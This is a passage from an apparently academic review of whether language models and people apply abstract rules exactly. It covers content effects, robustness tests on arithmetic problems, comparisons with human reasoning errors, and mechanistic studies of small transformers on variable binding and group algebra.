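The people in Webb and colleagues' study scored 51.5% on the two-step puzzles, a figure that four of the five models now exceed. Long and colleagues did not test the models on the ordinary alphabet, so the size of any drop is unknown, though for GPT-5.4 on one-step puzzles it could not exceed one percentage point. They used a single alphabet from the benchmark, which has been public since 2023, so newer models may have been trained on it.

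The weakest results come from puzzles that require replacing an out-of-place letter. On the two-step version, Qwen3.8-27B scored 3% and GLM-5.3 scored 7%. These scores don't establish that the models cannot apply the rule, because Long and colleagues counted only exact matches and so marked answers that followed another rule as wrong. When GPT-4 with code attempted ten such puzzles in 2024, it got all ten wrong, but every answer followed a valid alternative rule.

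### When the likely answer is wrong

The letter puzzles vary how familiar the material is. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) vary how probable the correct answer is as a piece of text, which is even less relevant to the rule. They reasoned that if training on autoregression, or next-word prediction, still shapes how a model performs other tasks, the model should do better when the right answer happens to be a likely sentence, even where a rule fully determines the answer.

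"Embers of Autoregression" reports that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were more accurate when the correct output was a probable sentence. GPT-4 decoded a simple cipher, in which every letter is shifted a fixed number of places, with 51% accuracy when the message was a probable sentence and 13% when it was improbable. It reversed a list of words with 97% accuracy when the result was a probable sentence and 53% when it was not. Difficulty reading the input probably does not explain the cipher result, because the encoded text looks like gibberish in both cases.

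The same happened when a rare rule replaced a common one of equal complexity. GPT-4 correctly multiplied 328 by 9/5 and added 32, the Celsius-to-Fahrenheit conversion, but gave 457.6 instead of 490.2 when asked to multiply by 7/5 and add 31. It decoded a sentence whose letters were shifted by 13 places, the most common shift on the internet, but failed when the same sentence was shifted by 12. The sentence was "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning", but GPT-4 decoded the 12-place version as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet."

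That mistake is more informative than the accuracy figures. GPT-4 wrote a fluent sentence with a similar beginning, as if it had decoded part of the message and filled in the rest with likely text. A procedure that shifted each letter separately and sometimes made errors would have produced misspelled words. We would expect GPT-4's mistake from approximate symbolic processing, although the model might also contain an exact shifting operation that a stronger tendency to write probable text overrides.

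Training for reasoning reduced the effect without removing it. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) reports several of the same tests on o1, an OpenAI model that writes out a hidden chain of reasoning before it answers. Its accuracy on the cipher still ranged from 47% for the least probable messages to 92% for the most probable. The accuracy gap between common and rare rules almost vanished. For example, o1 scored 100% when it formed acronyms from the first letters of words and 99.9% when it used the second letters. But using the second letters took far more reasoning tokens, so equal accuracy can hide a difference in difficulty. The gap returned on harder versions of the tasks. When every word in a list began with "i", o1 was better at sorting the list into alphabetical order than into reverse alphabetical order.

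Familiar content can also lower accuracy. *An AI Monkey Gets Grapes for Sure* (2026) reports a test of GPT-5, released in 2025, on the 256 forms of the classical syllogism, an argument with two premises such as "all A are B" and "all B are C". The researchers wrote each form in four ways. With ordinary words, GPT-5 judged 239 of the 256 correctly, or 93.4%. It judged all of them correctly only when long strings of random symbols replaced the words. If GPT-5 had used only the form of the argument, it would have scored the same in both conditions. The higher score with symbols is evidence against the idea that GPT-5 needs familiar material, and suggests that the meaning of the words interfered, as it does in people. Even when all its judgements were correct, roughly 10% of its explanations were wrong.

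### School arithmetic with new names and numbers

The best-known test of this kind uses GSM8K, a collection of arithmetic problems for schoolchildren. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 of these problems into templates with variables for the names and numbers, and generated 50 versions of each. Most of the 25 models they tested scored higher on the original 100 problems than on a typical set of new versions. Changing only the names had a smaller effect than changing the numbers, and for GPT-4o the overall drop was negligible. One explanation they offer is that some of the original problems had leaked into the training data.

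They also drew a stronger conclusion, that language models match patterns from training and do not perform formal reasoning. They based this partly on the spread in scores between sets of 100 problems, which exceeded 12 percentage points for one model, Gemma2-9B, and was about 15 for another. But chance alone can produce a spread of this size. If a model made independent errors on a fifth of all problems, regardless of the names and numbers in them, its score on a set of 100 would have a standard deviation of 4 points, and the best and worst of 50 sets would typically lie about 18 points apart. The spread therefore doesn't show that the names caused the model's errors.

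Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, re-examined the drop in 20 of the open models. Using a statistical model that accounts for differences in problem difficulty, they found a significant change in only 8. The new versions also contained larger numbers than the originals, contrary to what Mirzadeh and colleagues had reported, and adjusting for this removed the effect in half of those 8. The other 12 models may still have been affected, since a comparison with only 100 original problems can easily miss a drop of a few points.

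Długosz and colleagues changed the prompts to find out what had gone wrong in the 8 models. One format made the model list the given quantities under a heading before solving the problem, which reduces the amount of binding it has to do. Another had it write a short program, so that a computer did the arithmetic. The results differed between models in ways that a single robustness score would have hidden. For five of the models, the drop was no longer significant under any of the alternative formats, including one that only reworded the example solutions. For phi-2, a small model from Microsoft, the drop persisted in both ordinary-language formats but not in the two that used code, which suggests that arithmetic caused the drop.

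Mirzadeh and colleagues also added irrelevant remarks to the problems. In one, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The answer is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Such remarks lowered accuracy by up to 65%, and the re-analysis by Długosz and colleagues does not cover this part of the study. This result is harder to explain away than the effect of new numbers, but it concerns a different ability, because the model has to decide which statements belong in the calculation before it can apply any rule.

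Newer models are steadier on the same material. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) rephrased the same 100 problems, changed their format and surrounded them with distracting or lengthy text. Two models from 2025, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, largely withstood changes of wording and format. Distracting text made performance collapse only in GPT-4o-mini, from 2024. The large drops of 2024 were therefore specific to particular models and do not show that language models in general can only match patterns.

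### Rules described in words

In all these tests, the model might have seen something similar before. In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (September 2026) tried to prevent this by inventing languages with features that are rare or unknown in real ones. The models received a description of each language but no examples, so they had to follow stated rules instead of copying a pattern. The title refers to the claim that language models only recombine word sequences according to how often they occur together. Zimmerman and colleagues argue that if this were true, a model could not produce text that is improbable by those statistics but correctly follows the instructions.

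One experiment used three kinds of prompt. The first asked for an ordinary story. The second included a list of letter pairs that are rare in English but still asked for a story in English. The third presented the same pairs as the building blocks of a new language and asked for a story in that language. If models only repeat what they have just read, the second and third prompts should have similar effects. In GPT-4o's stories, rare pairs made up a median of 0.2% of all letter pairs with the second prompt and 57% with the third. For OLMo, an open model, the figures were 0.6% and 71%. Llama, which had only been trained to predict text, showed no reliable difference between the two prompts.

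In a second experiment, models had to accompany every verb with another verb that had a special ending. When the instructions required the second verb to be unrelated to the first, the two were less similar in meaning, as they should have been. In a third experiment, models had to translate into a language with its own word order and vocabulary. Some models produced translations that exactly matched the answer key, even in a version where the prompt and the answer had no characters in common.

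Zimmerman and colleagues conclude that the models form "meaning-mediated" abstractions, by which they mean that the content of an instruction explains the output better than surface statistics do. They do not attribute human-like understanding to the models, and they stress that plausible output does not reveal the mechanism behind it. Their conclusion seems justified, because repeating the prompt cannot explain the gap between 0.2% and 57%. But they test the rules themselves leniently, counting movement in the right direction as success and comparing many of the translations with random strings.

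The list also had a smaller effect when the task was to write plain English, where it should have had none. It increased the use of rare pairs in every model, and for Qwen, run with its reasoning mode on, they rose from zero to 2.1%. The models distinguished imperfectly between reading about a symbol and being told to use it. An exact operation on variables would not produce this effect, so the experiment that best refutes the parrot account also provides some evidence that the alternative is approximate.

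### From robustness to mechanism

Even if a model passed every test of this kind, more than one procedure could explain its answers, as with the ABA prompt. *A2RBench* (Ma, Ma and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example. From [1, 2] → [2, 4] and [3, 4] → [6, 8], a model may infer that it should double each element, double the first element and then the second, or apply some complicated polynomial. All three turn [5, 6] into [10, 12], as would a memorised table of doubles. A list of three elements would reveal the second procedure, and a number missing from the table would reveal the memorisation, but a finite set of tests always leaves other possible procedures.

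Ma and colleagues try to address this by asking models to state the rule they inferred and having a second language model grade it. This catches some lucky answers, but a stated rule may differ from the procedure that produced the answer, just as GPT-5 could judge a syllogism correctly and explain it wrongly.

A drop in accuracy is ambiguous too. Tokenisation can cause it, since a larger number may take up more tokens and be harder to add for that reason alone. The length of the task can also cause it. In *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (2025), models including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro applied one fixed rule repeatedly without tools. They were nearly always right on short sequences, but beyond a certain length the chance of a fully correct answer fell steeply, although neither the rule nor the type of content had changed. A third possible cause is an unclear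 prompt, such as one whose example fits both sorting and swapping.

Finding the rule may also be the hard part. Of the 14 models that Ma and colleagues tested on new rules, the best solved 39.8% of a representative subset, compared with 68.5% for people. One of their rules moves the item at position i of a list of length n to position i × k modulo n, where k is the smallest number above 1 that shares no factor with n. If a model never finds this rule, the test can't measure how exactly the model would apply it.

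A drop in accuracy is therefore most informative when the test changes something the rule ignores and keeps length, tokens and wording comparable. The cipher experiments come closest to this, but they show only that content affects the system somewhere between the prompt and the answer. The effect could arise in finding the rule, applying it or choosing the words. R. Thomas McCoy and Taylor Webb, whose experiments support different conclusions, joined Griffiths and colleagues in calling for comparisons of error patterns, response times and what the solver can put into words, as well as accuracy. The fluent but wrong decoding and the extra tokens that o1 used on rare rules are evidence of this kind.

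Success on much harder problems does not identify the mechanism either. By late 2026 language models had proved new theorems, and proof-checking software had verified some of the proofs step by step. These results show that the models can produce correct proofs, but the software does not check how the model found them. A system that only approximates logical inference can arrive at a correct proof if it makes enough attempts and discards the ones that fail.

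## Comparisons with human reasoners

Judging whether a model reasons like a person requires knowing how people reason. The best-known evidence that people use exact rules from early in life is a 1999 experiment by Gary Marcus and three colleagues. They played seven-month-old infants two minutes of syllables in groups of three. Some infants heard only ABA patterns, such as "ga ti ga", and others only ABB patterns, such as "ga ti ti". All the infants then heard new syllables in both patterns, such as "wo fe wo" and "wo fe fe", while the researchers measured how long each infant looked towards the sound. Fifteen of the 16 infants looked longer when the pattern was new to them, on average by about 40%.

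Two more experiments tested simpler explanations. The consonants in the first recording happened to follow a regular order, which infants might have learned instead of the rule. With syllables that avoided this problem, 15 out of 16 infants again looked longer for the unfamiliar pattern. ABB contains an immediate repetition and ABA does not, so the third experiment compared ABB with AAB, which both contain one. All 16 infants looked longer for the unfamiliar pattern.

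None of the test syllables occurred in the recording, so a learner that tracked only which syllable tends to follow which could not have told the test patterns apart. Marcus and colleagues concluded that infants also have a mechanism for manipulating variables, and argued that simple neural networks lacked one. Researchers who favoured statistical learning replied with networks that reproduced the infants' behaviour. *ManyBabies 3* (Visser, Geambasu and colleagues, 2026) describes the dispute as still unresolved.

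Infants might also distinguish the patterns by detecting whether and where a syllable repeats, without any general ability to work with variables. According to *The profile of abstract rule learning in infancy*, a 2019 meta-analysis by Rabagliati and colleagues, infants of the same age failed to learn the same patterns from tones or animal sounds. An exact rule would apply to any sounds that the infants could tell apart.

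Attempts to repeat the experiment have weakened the case further. The original effects were large, between 0.76 and 1.19 standard deviations, but the meta-analysis found an average of 0.25 across 91 studies. *Robustness of the rule-learning effect in 7-month-old infants* (Geambașu, Spit and colleagues, 2022) reports no effect in 96 infants tested with the original syllables in four Dutch laboratories. Visser and colleagues then tested infants aged 5 to 12 months in 30 laboratories, using new syllables suited to many languages, and analysed data from 650 infants. The infants looked for an average of 6.0 seconds when the pattern was familiar and 6.1 seconds when it was not, across 12 test trials. The data were about 30 times more probable if there was no effect than if there was one.

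Visser and colleagues cannot rule out that their syllables interfered with the result, and only 19 of their infants matched the original study in age, language and method. Looking time is an indirect measure, because an infant may notice a new pattern but not find it interesting. Follow-up studies are measuring pupil size and brain activity instead. For now, the infant experiments are too weak to support the claim that human thought starts out with exact operations on variables.

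### Where adults depart from the rules

Adults can state the ABA rule and apply it to anything, but they use rules much less exactly on other tasks. Peter Wason published the most famous example in 1968. Four cards show D, F, 3 and 7, and the rule is that a card with D on one side has 3 on the other. Participants choose which cards they must turn over to check the rule. Most people correctly choose D, but they choose 3 far more often than 7. Turning over the 3 is useless, since the rule allows any letter behind it, whereas a D behind the 7 would break the rule.

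People do much better when the same logic concerns a familiar social rule. When the rule is that people drinking alcohol must be at least 21, and the cards show beer, soda, 25 and 16, many more people correctly check the beer and the 16. Training in mathematics seems to help with the abstract version, but even mathematics students and academic mathematicians solved it less than half the time (Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2022, *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks*).

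The second classic example is belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. Suppose that all students read and that some people who read are professors. It doesn't follow that some students are professors, and most people see this. But many people accept the same form of argument when "are professors" is replaced with "write essays". In a 1983 experiment by Jonathan Evans and colleagues, participants accepted invalid arguments about 90% of the time when the conclusion was believable.

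Both findings are content effects, so both violate content independence. A defender of exact rules can reply that people have the rules but often fail to use them. If so, people should rely less on content when they take more time, but the evidence for this is mixed. In the experiments of Lampinen and colleagues, people who spent longer on the Wason task were more accurate. But the slowest 15% beat chance only with realistic rules, not arbitrary ones, where an exact rule would have helped most. The sample was too small to rule out a modest benefit with arbitrary rules too.

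### Content effects in models and people

Lampinen and colleagues made the first systematic comparison of content effects in models and people. They tested only models at first. In 2023 they added 985 people, who each answered one question per task. The five models included GPT-3.5 and three versions of Google's PaLM 2. The researchers wrote new problems for three tasks of increasing difficulty so that the models could not reproduce published answers.

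The easiest task required simple inferences about size, such as what follows if puddles are bigger than seas. People and models were nearly always right, and neither showed a detectable content effect. When judging syllogisms in the second task, people and all five models were more accurate when belief supported the logically correct answer. As in earlier studies of people, this was mainly because they tended to call an argument valid when its conclusion was believable.

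The third task was the Wason task, in which people and models had to pick exactly two cards, giving a one-in-six chance of guessing correctly. People did no better than chance overall, though they did better with realistic rules than with arbitrary ones. Three models showed the same clear advantage for realistic rules, and the advantage was borderline in the other two. The models were generally more accurate than the people.

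Syllogisms that were hard for people also tended to be hard for the models, even among problems of the same type. In the first two tasks, the models were more confident about problems that people answered quickly. Confidence was measured as the gap between the probabilities of the two most likely answers. This relationship held after the researchers controlled for content and for whether the answer was right. On the Wason task, however, confidence was unrelated to response time, and the models made different errors from people. People tended to pick the two cards named in the rule, while the models did this less often and more often picked a card to which the rule did not apply, such as F in Wason's version.

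By late 2025, the resemblance to human reasoners had weakened in the most accurate models. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025) reports a belief bias in 12 of 14 models, with accuracy averaging 10.8 percentage points higher on problems where logic agreed with belief than on problems where it did not. Llama 3.2 3B, a small model, scored 82% on the first kind and 35% on the second, while Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 100% and 99.2%. Gemini's small gap is weak evidence about how it reaches its answers, because a model that is nearly always right cannot have a large gap. Training a model to reason at length did not guarantee a small gap either, since the "thinking" version of Qwen3-Next 80B scored 86% and 58%. GPT-5 also did worse on syllogisms with ordinary words than on those with random symbols.

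The effect is not confined to syllogisms and card problems. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025), which looks for its cause in how models represent the two properties internally, cites evidence of it across several rules of propositional logic. Developers now treat it as a fault to remove. A 2026 competition in judging syllogisms, which *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (2026) describes, scores each system by the formula

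score = accuracy / (1 + ln(1 + CE)),

where CE is the size of the content effect. A system keeps full credit for its accuracy only if believability has no influence on its answers. Success in this competition therefore makes a system less like a person.

### Two meanings of "if"

A content effect lowers accuracy, but people also depart from formal logic in ways that are not mistakes. In logic, "if p, then q" is false only when p is true and q is false. If someone says "If Paul mows the lawn, he will get 50€" and Paul doesn't mow it, he could still get the money without making the statement false. Most listeners assume he won't get it. They read "if" as "if and only if", because the speaker would otherwise have little reason to mention the lawn. "If John is hungry, there is pizza in the oven" has the same form, but listeners may assume the pizza is there whether or not John is hungry.

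Morosi, Pantelidou and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the ongoing emergence of human-like reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested 313 people and 25 models on conditional sentences in Catalan, English, Italian and Spanish. In the critical cases, the condition was false because the lawn was unmown or John was not hungry. People said more than 88% of the time that Paul did not get the money when the lawn was unmown, and 57% of the time that there was pizza when John was not hungry. Since these rates add up to more than 145%, at least 45% of the people must have treated the two types of sentence differently at least some of the time.

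The models were more rigid than people. Twelve, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, followed the logical definition of "if", which gives neither question a definite answer, and so missed the answers that people gave. Eight read every "if" as "if and only if". One of these, Llama 3.3 70B, gave the expected answer in 97% of cases like Paul's but only 17% of cases like John's. The remaining five were inconsistent, tended to answer "yes" to everything, or got nothing right. Training for reasoning made no reliable difference.

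Morosi and colleagues conclude that the models process rules accurately but do not reason like people. The models' behaviour is clearly symbolic without being human-like, though this does not show whether the mechanism behind it is exact. Their explanation, that models favour literal meaning because they learned language without real situations to connect it to, is less well supported. Eight models did go beyond the literal meaning, but did so too often. The questions also began "Based on what Mary says, is it true that", which a model trained heavily on logic tests may treat as a request for strict deduction. Asking the same questions in the middle of an ordinary conversation would distinguish between the two explanations.

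### A network that makes human errors

The strongest match between a network and people comes from a small transformer trained for the purpose. In *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, Lake and Baroni (2023) taught 25 people an invented language whose instructions stood for rows of coloured circles. Some words meant a colour, and others meant an operation on the words around them, such as repetition. After 14 examples, participants interpreted new combinations exactly right in 80.7% of cases, and in 72.5% when the answer was longer than any they had seen.

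Their errors followed patterns. In 24.4% of them, people had translated each word into exactly one circle, as if the language had no operations. In other errors, they had kept the circles in the order of the words when an operation required a different order. These habits also appeared when another 29 people guessed the meanings of instructions without seeing any examples. Seventeen of the 29 gave answers that fitted both habits and gave every instruction a different meaning.

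The network was trained on a long series of such languages, each with randomly generated rules, and then received the same 14 examples as the people. With its weights fixed, it was right 82.4% of the time when its answers were sampled from its output probabilities. The best version of the network was right every time when it always gave its most likely answer. The network made the same kinds of errors as people but in different proportions. One-to-one translations made up 56.3% of its errors, more than twice the human share.

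But the errors were similar partly because Lake and Baroni mixed wrong answers of these types into the training targets, at roughly the rate people gave them. They compared several models by the log probability each assigned to all the human answers, where a value closer to zero means a better fit.

| Model | Fit to human answers |
|---|---|
| Symbolic program with random lapses | −538.8 |
| Network trained only on correct answers | −496.9 |
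| Network trained with human-like errors | −358.1 |
| Symbolic program with human-like errors | −357.2 |

Once the symbolic program had the same biases, it fitted people's answers as well as the network did. The experiment therefore refutes the claim that an ordinary network cannot generalise this systematically from a few examples, but these answers give no reason to prefer a network to a symbol system as an account of the human mind. The network was clearly better at predicting the guesses that people made without examples, but it had trained on other participants' guesses, while the symbolic program had only the three biases its designers gave it.

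### Reasoning without language

If people reason in language, then language models, which learn from text, might reason like people. Kean, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence from formal logical reasoning reveals that the language of thought*, tested whether people reason in language by studying two men with severe aphasia, a loss of language caused by brain damage. Neither could reliably tell who did what to whom in a sentence such as "The diver splashed the dolphin".

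In one test, the men had to work out a rule from examples such as [5, 7] → [7, 5, 7] and apply it to a new list of numbers. One man solved 19 of 25 rules and the other solved 39 of 40. Neither score differed significantly from those of 40 people of similar age without aphasia. Both men also scored well above average on a standard test with patterns of shapes.

Brain scans of healthy adults supported the same conclusion. The areas that process language responded only slightly more when people were finding a rule than when they were applying one they already knew, and no more to difficult written syllogisms than to easy ones. Finding rules instead engaged a network that is active in many demanding tasks. The harder syllogisms engaged a third set of areas rather than this network.

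These results imply that adults can work out and apply abstract rules without an intact language system. They do not show that people can learn to reason without language, because both men had language before their brain damage. The men did not attempt syllogisms, which require reading, so the evidence on pure deduction comes from the scans alone. The results also do not show what form the reasoning takes. Kean and colleagues favour a program-like language of thought that includes probabilities, but they list mental images and templates drawn from experience as other possibilities.

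The study leaves the main question about language models open. Human reasoning and human language use different brain areas, but a system trained on text could still develop its own mechanism for reasoning. The term "language model" describes what the system was trained on, not which part of a brain it resembles. The study does limit what other comparisons can show. Language models predict activity in the brain's language areas very well, but this is weak evidence that they reason as people do if human reasoning happens elsewhere. Finding rules and judging syllogisms also engage different brain areas, so people may not have a single way of reasoning that a model could share.

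### What shared errors can show

When a model and a person make the same mistake, the model may have learned it from people. Lampinen and colleagues used new problems, so their models could not have copied particular answers, but the models could still have picked up a general habit of accepting believable conclusions, which is presumably common in the training text. The cause is known for Lake and Baroni's network because the researchers put the errors into its training.

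The task itself may also produce the errors that models and people share. In the letter-string puzzles, GPT-4's errors followed a valid alternative rule almost exactly as often as people's did, but any solver that settled on such a rule would make these errors. Errors can also match by chance when there are few possible answers. If a Wason problem requires choosing exactly two of four cards, there are only five wrong answers, so two solvers that err at random will pick the same one a fifth of the time.

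A third possibility is that people and models perform the same kind of computation. Most of what people encounter and most of what models read is believable, so both may do better overall by letting plausibility influence their conclusions. Lampinen and colleagues consider this as likely a source of content effects as imitation. Even then, different procedures could produce the same effect. Suppose a solver is right on 70% of the syllogisms where logic and belief conflict. It might apply an exact rule to 70% of them and go by belief on the rest, much as in the popular theory that people have a slow, logical system and a fast, intuitive one. Or it might weigh logic against belief every time and have a 70% chance of being right on each problem. Both procedures give the same accuracy, but researchers could distinguish them in a model by checking the probability it assigns to the right answer,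 which would be near 0% or 100% under the first and near 70% under the second. With people, they could repeat the same problems and see whether the answers change.

Other measures can test some of these explanations but not all. Error types are useful when people and models share a specific error that is unlikely to arise by chance, and on the Wason task they are evidence against a common process. A match with human response times is harder to explain by imitation, since text rarely records how long its author took to think. But a difficult problem may slow people down and make a model less confident for unrelated reasons, so the task could still be the cause of the link that Lampinen and colleagues found.

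On some tasks that depend on a rule, people learn better when examples of one kind are grouped in blocks than when the kinds alternate. *The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning* reports the same advantage in networks trained on many related tasks, when they learn from examples in their input. Nobody had trained the networks to show this advantage, so imitation is an unlikely explanation. The advantage would be good evidence of a common computation only if systems that learn the same task in another way lacked it.

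A fair comparison should also account for how much data people and models have learned from, including earlier training. Lake and Baroni's participants and network saw the same 14 examples, but the network had already trained on many invented languages, while the participants had years of experience with a natural language.

The most direct way to test for imitation is to change the training, and Lampinen and colleagues propose experiments of this kind. If a model learned from text without human reasoning errors and still showed belief bias, it could not have copied the bias. Lake and Baroni's comparison is a small version of this experiment. When they trained their network without human-like errors, it predicted people's answers much less well, though still better than the symbolic program with random lapses. Most of the network's resemblance to people therefore came from imitation, and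 perhaps a small part from the way it learned.

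## Small networks trained on tasks that need variables

Researchers who train a small transformer from random weights on artificial data can choose everything it learns from. They can withhold certain combinations and test the network on them later. With a large language model, nobody can be sure what the training text contained, so a correct answer may always depend partly on a similar example. Researchers can also save copies of the small network's weights during training to see when each part of a mechanism appears.

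Wu, Geiger and Millière used this approach to study binding. Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, trained a network to run simple programs. Each program has 16 lines that assign a value to a variable and a 17th line that asks for the value of one variable. The variables are letters and the values are single digits. A shortened program looks like this:

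    a = 1
    b = a
    d = 2
    e = d
    c = b
    f = e
    #f:

The last line is a query for the value of f. Line 6 gives f the value of e, line 4 gives e the value of d, and line 3 sets d to 2, so finding the answer, 2, takes three steps, or hops. The other lines are distractors, which lead from c through b and a to 1. If the query were for c, the answer would be 1 and the lines about d, e and f would be the distractors.

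Equal numbers of the training programs needed one, two, three and four hops. In early experiments with simpler data, networks learned shortcuts, such as giving the value at the end of the longest chain. Wu and colleagues therefore generated programs with several long chains, some of which branched off the chain that led to the answer. The network had 12 layers and 37.8 million weights, less than a thousandth as many as Llama-3.1 70B. Its training data consisted of 450,000 programs and included no English or real computer code.

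### From guessing to following chains

At first the network learned only that the answer is a digit, and was right about 12% of the time. Around training step 800, its accuracy began to rise sharply, reaching 56%. It had learned to answer with the number on line 1 or, if line 2 also contained a number, sometimes with that one. Line 1 always contains a number, because there is no earlier variable to refer to, and long chains tend to start near the top. In the shortened program, answering with the number on line 1 gives 1, which is right for c and wrong for f. The network was right over 90% of the time when the answer was on line 1 and about 65% of the time when it was on line 2. Someone who saw only the 56% might have concluded that the network could follow chains about half the time.

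A second jump began around step 14,000 and took accuracy to 99%. It eventually passed 99.9% on new programs, whatever the number of hops. Five more training runs from different random weights went through the same three phases. In a separate run, Wu and colleagues withheld 10% of the variable-number pairings, and the network handled these as well as the others, so it had not memorised which value goes with which letter.

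To find the mechanism, Wu and colleagues used activation patching between programs that differed only in the number at the start of the relevant chain, such as d = 2 and d = 7, and looked for the parts that changed the answer from 2 to 7. They write 6.5 for head 5 in layer 6. For a three-hop program like the one above, their results suggest this route:

1. Heads 6.5 and 7.7 copy the value 2 from the end of line 3 to the "d" at the end of line 4.
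2. Heads 7.2, 8.3 and 9.4 copy it to the "e" at the end of line 6, and from there to the "f" in the last line.
3. Heads 11.2, 11.3 and 11.7 copy it to the final colon, where the network produces its answer.

Head 8.3 takes part in both the second and third hops, which suggests that the network reuses one operation at different points in the chain.

The network also encodes variable names and numbers separately. Wu and colleagues found 10 directions in the residual stream that encode the number and 26 that encode the variable's name. When they exchanged only the number directions between two programs, the answer changed as predicted in 92% of cases, compared with 87% for the name directions. A memory with addresses needs this separation so that a later line can find a value by its name.

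A probe could recover the full table of variables and values at the end of a line only 8.9% of the time. Spreading the table over many positions, each holding the value for its own line, would explain this better than Wu and colleagues' suggestion that the network tracks only the bindings it needs. Their suggestion can't be quite right, because a transformer of this type processes each token without access to later ones. Its internal state on the first six lines is therefore the same whether the last line queries c or f. If it carries the 2 forward along its chain, it has to do so before the query for f appears.

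### The heuristic that stayed

The network built its general mechanism on top of the line-1 heuristic and kept using the heuristic, whereas researchers often describe networks that suddenly learn to generalise as discarding their shortcuts. When the answer is on line 1, the fully trained network usually copies it straight to the final colon in one of its first layers, without passing it along the chain. Patching the colon at that depth changed the answer in over 80% of such programs throughout the later phases of training. The general mechanism overrides the heuristic when the two disagree. The line-2 heuristic mattered only early in training.

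Because the network kept the shortcut, it made errors when Wu and colleagues varied the number of lines from 2 to 25. Accuracy stayed high when the answer was on line 2 or later. When it was on line 1, accuracy fell sharply for programs shorter than 14 lines or longer than 17. The rule for following assignments is the same at every length, and the network had a mechanism that could apply it, but the shortcut, which depends on the familiar length, still overrode it. A network can thus contain a fairly general operation on variables and still be only approximately symbolic as a whole.

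Accuracy also remained high on chains of up to 13 hops, more than three times the longest in training, unless the answer was near the top of the program. This is good evidence that the network had not just learned four separate cases, but weaker evidence that it handles the longer chains with the same mechanism. The network has only 12 layers, so it cannot follow 13 hops by copying a value one link per layer. It must sometimes cover several links in one layer or use another method.

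Long chains may also make the problem easier. If these programs had the usual 16 assignments, a 13-hop chain would leave only three lines for distractors. A network could then always be right by giving the value at the end of the longest chain, which is the shortcut the training data were designed to prevent. A stricter test would add distractor chains as long as the relevant one.

The patching results are inconclusive because they cover at most four hops. Even at four hops, Wu and colleagues could trace the value only partway along the chain, although the network nearly always answered correctly. The network may have stored the value in more than one place, so changing one had no effect.

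### Letters with no fixed meaning

In Wu and colleagues' programs, the letters are arbitrary but a 2 is always a 2. Todd, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Algebra*, removed this remaining fixed meaning. Their networks learned to calculate in groups. A group is a set of elements with an operation that combines any two of them into an element of the same set, subject to a few laws. One example is a clock with only the hours 0, 1 and 2, on which 1 + 1 = 2 and 1 + 2 = 0. Todd and colleagues replaced the elements with letters and assigned the letters afresh in every sequence. If k stands for 0, m for 1 and t for 2, a short sequence might be

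    mk = m, mm = t, mt =

and the right answer is k. In the next sequence, k might stand for something else, so the network has to work out the relations between the letters from the facts it is given.

The main network had four layers and was trained on sequences of 200 facts, drawn from groups with 3 to 10 elements. A network can answer about 90% of the questions in sequences that long by copying, so Todd and colleagues also tested it on sequences that contained neither the fact in question nor its reverse. It was still nearly always right when given enough facts. They isolated three mechanisms by intervening on its internal state.

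The first is copying. Attention head 3.6 attends to an earlier fact with the same two letters and copies its answer. If only the reverse appears earlier, such as "tm = k" when the question is "mt =", the head copies that answer. Patching this head's output into sequences where copying was impossible raised the probability of the copied answer by 91 percentage points on average. No other head had an effect above 8 points.

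Identity recognition uses the element that leaves the others unchanged, as 0 does in addition. The fact "mk = m" shows that this element is k, so the answer to "kt =" must be t. Head 3.1 raises the scores of both letters in the question, and head 3.6 lowers the score of the identity element, leaving t as the answer. Todd and colleagues induced this behaviour artificially by shifting the network's internal state for an ordinary question towards its typical state for identity questions. The network then favoured both letters about equally. When they also added a false fact that made one letter look like the identity, that letter's score fell.

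The network can also find an answer by elimination. In a group, combining m with different elements gives different results, so the facts "mk = m" and "mm = t" rule out m and t as answers to "mt =", leaving only k. Todd and colleagues found that one part of the internal state encodes which letters belong to the group and another encodes which letters the facts rule out. When they copied the first part from one sequence into another, the network gave the answer implied by the new combination in up to 99.8% of cases.

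### Algebra or a set of partial rules

All three mechanisms work on letters whose meaning changes from sequence to sequence, so they come close to content independence. The network was also nearly perfect on three groups it had never seen, although each had eight elements, a size that occurred in training. Elimination also worked in quasigroups, which obey the cancellation law but need not obey the other laws of a group. When elimination was enough to determine the answer, accuracy reached 100% with about 50 facts, but on quasigroup questions in general it never exceeded 50% without copying.

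But the network is weak at using associativity, the group law that (xy)z = x(yz). Suppose that gh = y, xg = f and fh = z. Then xy = x(gh) = (xg)h = fh = z. On questions that could be solved this way, without copying, the network was right 40% to 66% of the time, depending on the number of facts. Other networks that had learned the overall task well scored 52% to 88%. Unlike the three isolated mechanisms, this derivation uses the result of one step as the input to another, so the weakness concerns repeated composition. Yet the network did well on a semigroup, a structure whose only law is associativity, which is hard to reconcile with these scores unless that semigroup was easy.

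The copying head also promotes the answer to the reversed question in groups where order matters, even though that answer is often wrong. When only the reversed fact was available in these groups, the head's preferred answer was right 32.5% of the time. The network is accurate on these groups overall when it has enough facts, so other components presumably correct the head. Elimination is not fully reliable either. Accuracy on the questions it could solve fell from 97% with 50 facts to 76% with 200, although the additional facts didn't change the answer.

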